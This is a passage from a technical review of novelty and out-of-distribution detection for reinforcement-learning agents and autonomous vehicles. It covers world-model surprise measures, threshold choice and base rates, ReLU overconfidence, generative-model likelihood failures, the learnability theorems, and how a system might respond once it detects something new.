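Haider and colleagues built a detector of this kind from an ensemble of five networks. Each network takes the current state and action and outputs a mean and a variance for each number that describes the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network's output. It then compares all 1,000 predictions with the real next state and uses the smallest error as its score, so an event counts as familiar if any prediction was nearly right.

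This detector's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96 after severe changes. The researchers also tried the variance of the 1,000 predictions, which doesn't require waiting for the outcome, but its AUC was only 0.48 to 0.74. They suspect that the networks often made similar wrong predictions with too much confidence. This is some evidence against using ensemble disagreement, but the test didn't isolate disagreement, because the variance also included the uncertainty within each network.

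*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses the world model that some reinforcement-learning systems already contain. It works mainly with DreamerV2, which learns a world model and then trains a policy inside it. DreamerV2 describes the current situation by a set of variables, $z_t$, which it estimates twice. The first estimate uses only $h_t$, a summary of what has happened so far. The second also uses the new image, $x_t$. If the world behaves as it did in training, the image adds little and the two estimates are similar.

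The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_z P(z) \ln \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

Suppose a world model gives a 1% probability that the lane ahead is blocked, and raises this to 99% after receiving an image. The divergence of the second estimate from the first, which researchers call surprise, is 4.5 nats. If the model had given 99% both times, the surprise would be 0.

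Surprise on its own still needs a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues replaced the threshold with a limit that the model computes afresh for every image:

1. Calculate the surprise, which is the divergence between the estimate from history and image together and the estimate from history alone.
2. Erase the history, which gives an empty summary $h_0$, and estimate $z_t$ twice more, once from the image alone and once from nothing.
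3. Calculate how far each of these new estimates is from the estimate based on both history and image. Subtract the distance for the image alone from the distance for nothing. The result shows how much the image helps when the model has no history.
4. Raise an alarm if the surprise is greater than this result.

In symbols, an observation counts as normal as long as

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)] \le \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]$$

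Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a familiar corridor the surprise is 1, the distance for nothing is 10, and the distance for the image alone is 3. The limit is 10 − 3 = 7, so there is no alarm. When an unfamiliar object appears, the surprise rises to 8. The distance for the image alone also rises, to 6, because the model interprets the new image poorly without its history. The limit falls to 10 − 6 = 4, and the detector raises an alarm. An unfamiliar image can therefore both raise the surprise and lower the limit.

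The researchers tested the method in Atari games, simulated robot tasks, and MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. They trained an agent in the normal version, moved it to an altered one without retraining it, and recorded 300 episodes. They compared the method with RIQN, an earlier detector based on an ensemble. The table shows some of the results, with delay measured as the average number of time steps from when the change first became observable to the alarm.

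| Environment and change | Delay, KL method | AUC, KL method | Delay, RIQN | AUC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Boxing: a boxer has one arm | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Walking robot: high friction | 5.93 | 0.99 or more | 13.6 | 0.722 |
| Cart and pole: slight noise | 24.1 | 0.853 | 3.67 | 0.99 or more |
| Four-legged robot: low damping | 89.8 | 0.512 | 94.3 | 0.426 |

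The KL method raised false alarms in at most 1% of cases in every normal environment, while RIQN averaged 28% in the robot tasks and 31% in the Atari games. Some of RIQN's short delays may therefore be luck, since a detector that raised alarms at random in a quarter of all time steps would have an average delay of only three steps. Random alarms in 1% of steps would give an average delay of 99 steps. In the four-legged robot, the KL method took about 90 steps to react to low damping and about 113 to react to high damping, with an AUC of about 0.51, so it probably didn't detect these changes.

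The method also worked with a transformer-based world model, but reacted more slowly. In Freeway, the average delays rose from almost nothing to between 3 and 13 steps. The method can't be applied to world models that generate images directly by diffusion, because these don't produce the estimates of $z_t$ that it compares.

One test shows how much such an alarm depends on the agent's history. An agent had learned to walk from the left of a small grid world, through a door, to a goal on the right, so it had almost never looked back at the door. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only transitions involving the disabled goal as novel. The detector also flagged views of the door, and its accuracy was 49%. After they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%. The alarms about the door were correct under the agent-relative definition of novelty, but they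 would be of little use to an operator looking for changes in the world.

### Surprise in newer world models

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot whose world model predicts observations and rewards several steps ahead. The method registers a change when the error in either prediction departs from its normal level. It assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. That assumption is reasonable for a small system trained from scratch, but less so for a car whose world model learned from internet videos. Such a model might predict an elephant's movements quite well even though the car's policy had no experience of elephants.

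*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) divides the prediction error by the standard deviation that the model predicts. If the robot's position is 0.6 metres from the prediction, the result is 3 when the predicted standard deviation is 0.2 metres, but only 1 when it is 0.6 metres. The method then averages the result over several time steps and uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare it with normal reference runs. It also checks whether the model's estimate of the robot's own dynamics has moved away from the reference. Dividing by the predicted standard deviation prevents false alarms in situations that are hard to predict. But if the model responds to a new event by predicting a larger standard deviation, the division makes the event look less surprising.

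*FARM* (2026) adds a small model to a pretrained world model, which it leaves unchanged. At each replanning step, the small model reads the world model's internal state, compresses it to 32 numbers, and outputs a risk score. Because the small model learns from examples of failure, it is better suited to recognising when a known kind of failure is approaching than to detecting a new kind of event.

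A planner can also check for novelty before acting. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, used a planner that tries out sequences of actions in a world model and chooses one that ends close to a goal. They passed every predicted state through an autoencoder and added the reconstruction error as a penalty, which steered the planner towards familiar states. In simulated tests with a robot arm, their measure of the distance between the final state and the goal fell by 7% for granular material, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. Each result averages only five scenes and uses the best of several penalty weights for that material. With a weight of 0.125, the best value for rope, the result for granular material was worse than without the detector.

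Surprise can also help a system decide which sensors to trust. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) found that a world model's surprise grew as noise was added to the sensors of simulated cars and robots. The paper's agent looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. In CARLA, it kept earning high rewards as up to five sensors failed, as long as at least one still worked. With a single sensor, the agent can reject a badly corrupted image and act on its world model's prediction instead.

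Favouring the least surprising interpretation is useful when a lens is dirty, but it could be dangerous when the world has changed. If a camera shows an elephant and the radar reading is ambiguous, that interpretation may be an empty road. Surprise means that prediction and observation don't match, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

### Choosing a threshold

All these scores vary a little from moment to moment even when nothing is new, so calling an event "significantly" new requires a threshold score. Lowering the threshold catches more new events but also causes more false alarms.

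Developers can set a threshold without any examples of new events. They record scores in normal operation and choose a level that only one score in 1,000 exceeds, which fixes the rate of false alarms. But they can't find out from normal data how many new events the threshold will miss, so Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues are partly right to object that choosing a threshold requires some idea of the new events to come, which developers don't have. The tests with the four-legged robot show that replacing the threshold with a computed limit doesn't avoid this problem.

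Haider and colleagues compared simple rules for setting the threshold from normal data. Using the highest normal score worked well in three of their four tasks but badly for the running robot, where using the average was much better. They attribute this to that task's longer runs, which lasted 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200. A longer recording contains more random peaks, so its highest score tends to be higher even if the robot behaves no differently. A threshold set at a fixed percentile wouldn't have this tendency.

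Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong in nearly all its alarms if new events are rare. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector flags 95% of novel frames and 1% of ordinary ones. The probability that a flagged frame is really novel is

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.94\%$$

At ten frames a second, a car processes a million frames in about 28 hours of driving. Of these, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 ordinary frames, or about one false alarm every ten seconds. For half of its alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,500.

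Published tests can easily hide this problem. In the experiments by Haider and colleagues, about half of the moments came after a disturbance. On such data, 99% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct. An AUC doesn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common new events are.

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. In this example, it raises the probability of novelty from 0.01% to 0.94%. That increase may justify saving the frame for engineers or running a slower, more accurate check, but it would not justify braking hard every ten seconds.

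### Gathering evidence over several time steps

A new object usually stays in view for more than one frame, so a detector can wait for more evidence. If the errors in different frames were independent, a second alarm in a row would raise the probability of novelty from 0.94% to 47%, and a third would raise it to 99%.

In practice, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is likely to cause another in the next. Suppose 1% of ordinary frames raise a false alarm, and each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. Then 0.81% of ordinary frames start a run of at least three false alarms, so waiting for three in a row barely helps. Combining different kinds of detector may work better if they make different mistakes.

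A common way to accumulate evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which RIQN uses. It keeps a running total $S_t$ of how far each score $e_t$ exceeds its normal level $\mu$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \mu - \Delta)$$

The allowance $\Delta$ brings the total back to zero during normal operation. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Let the normal level be 1, the allowance 0.5 and the threshold 2. A single score of 3, perhaps from a flash of sunlight, raises the total to 1.5, and three normal scores bring it back to 0. If the score stays at 2, the total grows by 0.5 at each step and triggers an alarm after four steps. At ten steps a second, this takes 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres.

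How long to wait before raising an alarm depends on the event. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues define novelties as permanent changes, for which a delay of a few steps is often acceptable. If a mattress falls off a lorry just ahead, there is no time to average uncertainty over many steps. Engineers could add a second, higher threshold that triggers an alarm immediately, so that only weaker signals have to accumulate.

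### Relevance to the task

An event can be new, obvious and lasting without mattering to the system. In tests by Haider and colleagues, changes of about 1% had almost no effect on the policies' rewards, and the detector did little better than guessing. They consider this acceptable because the policies still worked. However, severe changes in CartPole reduced the reward by only 2%, and the detector still picked them up with an AUC of 0.96. An alarm there would have correctly signalled something new but been mostly unnecessary.

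McAllister and colleagues tried to make a detector respond only to novelty that matters. Their small robot car has to avoid collisions indoors. A corridor with walls of a new colour shouldn't trigger an alarm, but an unfamiliar obstacle should. Their method has four steps:

1. An autoencoder trained on familiar images compresses the new image into a probability distribution over its 32 numbers.
2. The method draws several sets of numbers from this distribution and turns each into an image. Since the autoencoder can produce only the kinds of images it trained on, each result is a familiar-looking version of the new scene.
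3. An ensemble, or a similar model that represents its own uncertainty, predicts from each version how soon the car will crash if it carries out its planned actions.
4. The car asks for help if $\mu - \beta\sigma < 2$ seconds, where $\mu$ is the average predicted time to a collision, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the car is.

If only the walls have a new colour, the versions may differ in colour, but the corridor has the same shape in all of them, so the predictions agree. If a traffic cone appears for the first time, the versions may show different kinds of obstacle, so the predictions vary. The car subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations from the average predicted time. Suppose the average is 5 seconds and $\beta$ is 2. If the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds, the result is 4 seconds and the car drives on. If the standard deviation is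 2 seconds, the result is 1 second and the car asks for help. Using several versions matters because a single best guess could be badly wrong, for instance if it turned a foreign stop sign into a familiar sign that means "go".

In simulation, the method improved the balance between safety and independence with new wall and floor textures and with cones, although the advantage with cones was clear mainly when the car rarely asked for help. The researchers also trained the method on recordings of a real remote-controlled car in one building and tested it on recordings from another. The table shows the percentage of crashes each method would have prevented, by how much of the time the car drove itself.

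| What triggers a request for help | 50% of the time | 70% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Collision predicted by one network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Collision predicted by an ensemble, with its uncertainty | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| The same, using familiar-looking versions of the image | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

These figures assume that asking for help always prevents the crash. Even with that assumption, the detector of unfamiliar images in the first row prevented less than a quarter of crashes, whereas a car that asked for help at random half of the time should prevent roughly half. This may be because a car about to hit a wall faces a plain surface, which is easy to reconstruct. Novelty by itself was a bad guide to danger in this experiment. This doesn't refute Richter and Roy, whose robot only switched to a safe behaviour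 in novel surroundings, so unnecessary alarms did less harm.

Most of the improvement came from predicting collisions and accounting for the ensemble's uncertainty. Translating the images into familiar ones added only one or two percentage points, and made the result slightly worse when the car drove by itself 90% of the time. McAllister and colleagues don't guarantee that the method will work on a given new input, since the autoencoder that translates the images may itself fail on unfamiliar ones.

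In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Chen, Yoon and Shao also judge novelty relative to a trained model, using what the model has learned for its own predictions. Both approaches depend on the task being defined correctly. McAllister's car has to predict only collisions, and an officer's raised palm doesn't make a collision with the officer any more likely. A detector based on that task could therefore treat the gesture as irrelevant. To respond to the gesture, the system would need both a task that includes obeying traffic signals and training data from which it could learn that gestures are sometimes signals.

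## When does a model stay confident about something new?

A detector that predicts only collisions will miss an officer's raised palm because its task doesn't include gestures. Detectors also miss new events that their task does cover. A network's confidence can rise as its inputs move away from the training data, a model trained on familiar images can rate unfamiliar ones as more likely, and the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake. Sometimes the input doesn't contain the difference that matters. The detector raises no alarm in any of these cases, so the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that a situation is familiar than an alarm is that it's new.

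### Confidence that grows with distance

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a classifier almost always becomes nearly certain of one class if the input moves far enough away. The argument has four steps:

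1. A ReLU's output is a straight line with one bend. A network of ReLUs therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions have no dents, so the line cannot return to one that it has left. Since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region and stay there.
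3. In that region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between the highest score and the others therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. The softmax step turns these gaps into probabilities, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

If two classes have scores of $0.3\alpha$ and $0.1\alpha$ in the final region, the first has a probability of 55% when $\alpha$ is 1, 88% when it is 10, and 99.995% when it is 50. Confidence fails to approach 100% as $\alpha$ grows only when the leading classes tie, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

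Kang and colleagues found that outputs drift towards a cautious default as inputs become less familiar, but they studied a different kind of unfamiliar input. Theirs matched the learned patterns poorly, which weakened the signal inside the network, while Hein and colleagues made the input itself larger. An unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph is probably closer to the first kind, and a broken sensor that reports a speed of 10,000 metres per second is closer to the second.

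Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images. Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem still occurs with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they cut the values back to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. The network's average confidence was also 80% on photographs of house numbers, which it wasn't trained on, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs.

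Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training examples, do become uncertain far from the data, giving all classes almost equal probabilities. They concluded that adjusting a ReLU network's probabilities afterwards cannot fix its overconfidence, because an input far enough from the data will reach the confidence threshold wherever it is set.

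### Foreign images with high likelihoods

A generative model learns how likely different inputs are, so it seems well suited to recognising unlikely ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), using Glow, a model that can calculate the exact probability density of any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then gave it images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

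The results are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits that an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each number in the image. A lower value means the image is more likely under the model. The familiar test photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the house-number images would need about 3,300 fewer bits each, on average. A detector that rejected unlikely images would therefore have rejected the familiar photographs first.

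The same thing happened when the researchers trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and when they replaced Glow with two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more likely than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of pixel values. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose it describes each pixel by a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For new data with the same mean and variance $s^2$, the average log-density is

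$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This rises as $s^2$ falls, even if the model describes its training data perfectly. The derivation relies on a rough approximation, but an experiment supports the result. Making images greyer, which reduces the spread, raised their likelihoods, and images of a single colour scored highest. By the same reasoning, thick smoke that turns a street scene a uniform grey could give the image a higher likelihood than any clear view of the street.

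A detector could also raise an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high, which would catch the house numbers. However, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that different definitions of a typical likelihood flag different inputs, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

They also argue that a model that fits familiar data better may not be better at detecting new data. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and new values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred correctly on 0 scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUC works out at about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but it scores larger values as more suspicious, which is the right order here, and its AUC is 0.92.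 The right order depends on where the new values lie, which can't be learned from familiar data.

### Ensembles that agree

Training several models did not solve this problem in one experiment, even though different models might make different mistakes. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five copies of Glow from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, but the house numbers still scored higher, by nearly the same margin. For one version of Glow, their analysis predicts this result whatever the weights are, so adding more copies would not help.

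The experiment averaged the five copies' outputs and did not measure how much they disagreed. They might have disagreed more about house numbers than about animals, and Nalisnick and colleagues mention that Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang detected foreign images by using an ensemble with a different score. Still, the result shows that separately trained models can share a large error. The copies had the same architecture, training data and objective, and differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training.

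Li and colleagues' more general criticism is that as familiar data accumulates, the models that fit it become more alike, so their disagreement shrinks. With unlimited familiar data, the disagreement would vanish, even though new kinds of object would still exist. In their experiment, a classifier used features from a pretrained network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and they calculated the remaining uncertainty about its last-layer weights. More training data reduced this uncertainty and made the classifier worse at detecting new classes, until it detected them about as poorly as a single model.

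This criticism applies only to weights that the familiar data can determine. Without weight decay, copies of the simple braking policy from earlier would keep disagreeing about the officer's palm, however long they trained on data without officers. The pretrained features in the experiment probably all varied within the three familiar classes, so more data could determine every weight. Disagreement is therefore most useful when a new event activates a feature that stayed inactive during training, and least useful when it produces a new mixture of features that were active in training.

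### When the input hides the difference

Some new events produce exactly the same input as familiar ones. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, give the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A policy trained there may represent an ambulance and a large white car identically, and so keep driving when it should pull over. Let $g$ be the function that turns a real situation $s$ into the policy's input. If

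$$g(s_{\text{ambulance}}) = g(s_{\text{car}})$$

then every score calculated from that input is the same in both situations. It makes no difference whether the score is a distance, a likelihood or the disagreement of a thousand models.

The ambulance is an illustration; the experiments used two simple video games. In one, a version of Flappy Bird, an agent steered a bird between pipes. During training, it earned reward for flying high before each pipe. In the "real" version of the game, some pipes were copper, and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near those. Its input did not include the pipes' material.

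The agent therefore needed help from an adviser that knew the material, which commented on the agent's actions or demonstrated the right ones. From this feedback, the agent learned to predict which of its observations were blind spots. An observation was a blind spot if the agent's usual action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that could produce it. In later games, the agent asked the adviser what to do whenever it predicted a blind spot. The table shows the results with a lenient adviser, which objected only to more serious mistakes.

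| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| From corrections of its own actions | −125 | 14% |
| From demonstrations, with every difference counted as a possible mistake | −186 | 23% |
| From demonstrations, with the adviser reviewing each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Always asked | 13 | 100% |

Learning from corrections removed more than half of the loss with relatively few questions, but the agent still did far worse than one that always asked. With the reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than one that never asked. The adviser had demonstrated flying low but judged the agent's different actions at the start to be safe, so the agent did not ask there and then flew high.

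The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. Ambulances, for example, may tend to be large and white. If they look exactly like ordinary white vans to the car, it has to ask about every white van. The car can learn from a single objection that an observation is a blind spot, but it can't be sure that an observation is safe even after a hundred approvals, because the next white van may be an ambulance.

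A difference that isn't visible in the first observation can sometimes become apparent from what happens next. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their world-model detector in grid worlds that looked identical to the training environment until the agent tried to open a door that no longer opened or pick up a key that could not be moved. A car might similarly detect that a "white van" is driving through red lights, although it may then be too late to make room for it.

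### Do common detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues think these failures have a common cause. Most detectors for classifiers measure either how far an input's features lie from those of the training data or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution. A classifier can learn to distinguish cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

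In one experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Larger models had similar problems. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and new images, using examples of both. Real detectors don't get examples of the new images in advance, but even with them, this classifier made errors on difficult datasets. With the largest model they tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, its AUC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They also found that the features that best detected one set of new images made the detector worse on others.

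They call the remaining errors irreducible, which is too strong. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer discards. Rabinowitz and colleagues improved detection by using such information.

The argument also doesn't explain why these detectors work as often as they do. One possible explanation, from Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, is that new objects tend to activate familiar features more weakly, so a classifier's features carry some information about novelty even though nobody trained them to. A deployed system may not need the answer to Li and colleagues' question, because it is often more useful to predict whether the policy's action will be right, as in McAllister and colleagues' collision detector. Li and colleagues' criticism still applies to that approach, because uncertainty about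 the action can be low when the action is wrong.

A model can also make the opposite error, being highly uncertain when nothing is new, for a similar reason. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, show objects from more than one class. A classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose for them, even though they come from the same source as its training data. Li and colleagues found that common uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. Measuring disagreement between models instead of total uncertainty should reduce these false alarms, as it does at an amber light.

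False alarms also occur when the input has changed but the policy still works, as with a slightly different camera. Engineers design and train networks so that such changes affect the output as little as possible, which also makes the changes harder to detect from the output.

### Near and far in benchmark tests

Researchers call new inputs "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they don't. In a common test, they set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many new inputs it accepts. The table shows results from Hein and colleagues, who used the classifier's confidence as the score. For the last column, half of the training images were noise that had been altered to make the network as confident as possible, and the network learned to give every class equal probability on these images.

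| Familiar images | New images | Missed after ordinary training | Missed after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Grey photographs | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
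| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Random noise | 81.8% | 0.0% |

Training with noise nearly eliminated errors on some of the images that were very unlike the training data, but hardly helped with those that were similar to it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network missed more house numbers than CIFAR-100 images, so images that look very different to a person can still be hard for a detector to catch.

These networks are small and date from 2018, but new inputs that resemble the training data are still hard to detect. Li and colleagues tested 14 newer models trained to classify ImageNet photographs. On average, detectors based on the models' output scores missed more than 60% of new images. On one class of striped textures, they did about as well as guessing. A language model that classified the relationship between pairs of sentences with 96% accuracy failed to flag more than 92% of examples from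 each of two other datasets as new. One of these datasets, SNLI, has the same task as the training data, so the model's confidence there may often have been justified.

No detector was best in every test. Using the highest class probability remained competitive with more elaborate scores. Methods that combine features with output scores did better on some datasets, but not consistently. Pretraining on more varied images generally helped, although progress was slow on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

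Training on examples of new images helps when the examples resemble the new images the system later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to give low confidence on a broad collection of outside images improved detection on most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. Hein and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy from training with noise, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary test images.

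### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper on what an algorithm can learn about new inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, can match the best available detector as closely as we like. The same amount of data must be enough for every combination of familiar and new inputs under consideration.

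If any combination of familiar and new inputs is possible, detection is not learnable. Suppose a camera produces the same image for a white van, which is familiar, and an ambulance, which is new. The best rule accepts the image in a place where ambulances are rare, but flags it in a place where nearly all such images show ambulances. The training data contains no ambulances, so it is the same for both places. The algorithm must therefore return the same rule for both and will be wrong in one of them, however much data it has.

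Fang and colleagues show that detecting new inputs can be unlearnable even if familiar and new inputs never overlap. When they don't overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has little practical value by itself.

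The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but they don't show that detectors usually fail. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and they also prove positive results for narrower cases. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single classifier can be nearly optimal on both the familiar data and all the new data that may accompany it. They expect this to be possible for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data.

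Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the existing theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They relax the requirement that the same amount of data be enough in every case, and show that several negative results then become positive. The theorems of Fang and colleagues also assume that the algorithm learns only from familiar data, so they don't apply to a system that has examples of new events, a second sensor, or feedback from an adviser.

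### How much silence is worth

Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and misses 60% of new ones, close to the average in Li and colleagues' tests. An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is new by

$$\frac{0.40}{0.05} = 8$$

while silence multiplies them by

$$\frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.63$$

If one input in 10,000 is new, an alarm raises the chance that an input is new to about one in 1,250, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 16,000. Most alarms are still false, but an alarm changes the odds far more than its absence does.

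The more accurate a detector is, the more its silence lowers the odds that an input is new. If it missed only 5% of new inputs and flagged 1% of familiar ones, its silence would divide those odds by about 20. But developers can measure the miss rate only on the new inputs in their tests. And if a car represents an ambulance exactly as it would a white van, the detector stays silent equally often for both, so its silence is no evidence of which one is ahead.

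### Independent monitors

A second monitor can catch some of the new events that the first one misses. Suppose each misses 60% of them. If their misses are independent, together they miss 36%. If they miss the same events, the second adds nothing. For an intermediate case, suppose 40% of new events are invisible to both monitors because neither input contains the relevant feature, and each monitor independently misses a third of the rest. Each still misses 60% on its own, and together they miss about 47%. Adding more monitors whose inputs also lack that feature could not bring this below 40%.

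Using two monitors also produces more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of familiar inputs and either can raise the alarm, together they flag almost 10%.

A monitor is most valuable if it receives different information from the model it checks. A second network trained on the same simulated images may miss the same things, even if its architecture is different. A microphone could pick up the siren of an ambulance that the camera system represents as a van. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the adviser could be a person or a machine with complementary sensors. Lidar, for example, measures shape but not colour, which a camera records. Different sensors can still fail together, for instance in thick smoke, and software that reduces all their data to the same list of bounding boxes can discard information that only one of them captured.

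Developers can estimate how often two monitors miss the same events by staging events that neither was trained on and comparing which ones each monitor misses. The estimate applies only to the kinds of event the developers thought to stage.

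## What should a system do once it has recognised an unfamiliar event?

A novelty alarm is a reason to distrust the policy, but it doesn't identify a better action. Hard braking is right for a mattress in the lane, but may be wrong for sudden smoke on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The best response depends mainly on how much time is left and which safe actions the system can still take without the policy.

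### What each response requires

| Response | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Act more cautiously | A planner that can compare actions by their risk | Every available plan may be bad |
| Gather information | Time, and an observation that could change the decision | The danger gets closer in the meantime |
| Return to familiar states | A familiar state within reach | A familiar state may still be dangerous |
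| Defer | A helper who answers in time and knows better | The helper may be slow or wrong |
| Switch to a fallback | A simpler behaviour, prepared in advance, that still works | The new event may disable the fallback too |
| Stop | Room to stop, and a safe place to stand | Other vehicles may hit the stopped car or get stuck behind it |
| Adapt | Feedback, and mistakes that the system can survive | Learning takes too long for an emergency |

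A system can use several of these responses in turn. A car that meets an officer signalling through smoke might slow down at once, look again from closer, and ask a remote operator if the gesture is still unclear. Slowing down early is often useful because it leaves time for the other responses. A fallback is quicker than asking an operator, but it must not depend on whatever has become unreliable. Richter and Roy's robot met this requirement because its safe behaviour did not use the neural network.

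Gathering information is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. Suppose driving on has a 1% chance of causing an accident with a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 10 units. If a second look reduces the chance to 0.1%, it reduces the expected loss by 9 units, minus any loss from taking the look. If the car is going to brake whatever it sees, the second look has no benefit. Getting some information requires an action, such as braking lightly to test for ice before a bend.

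### When is asking worth the cost?

Suppose a wrong action costs 1,000 units and a request for help costs 2, mostly for the helper's time. If the policy's action has a probability $p$ of being wrong, acting alone costs $1{,}000p$ on average. With a helper who is always right and answers immediately, the system should ask whenever

$$1{,}000\,p > 2, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.2\%$$

Real helpers make mistakes and take time. Let $q$ be the helper's chance of error, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a request, $t$ the waiting time and $d$ the cost of each second of waiting. Asking is then worthwhile if

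$$(p - q)\,L > c + d\,t$$

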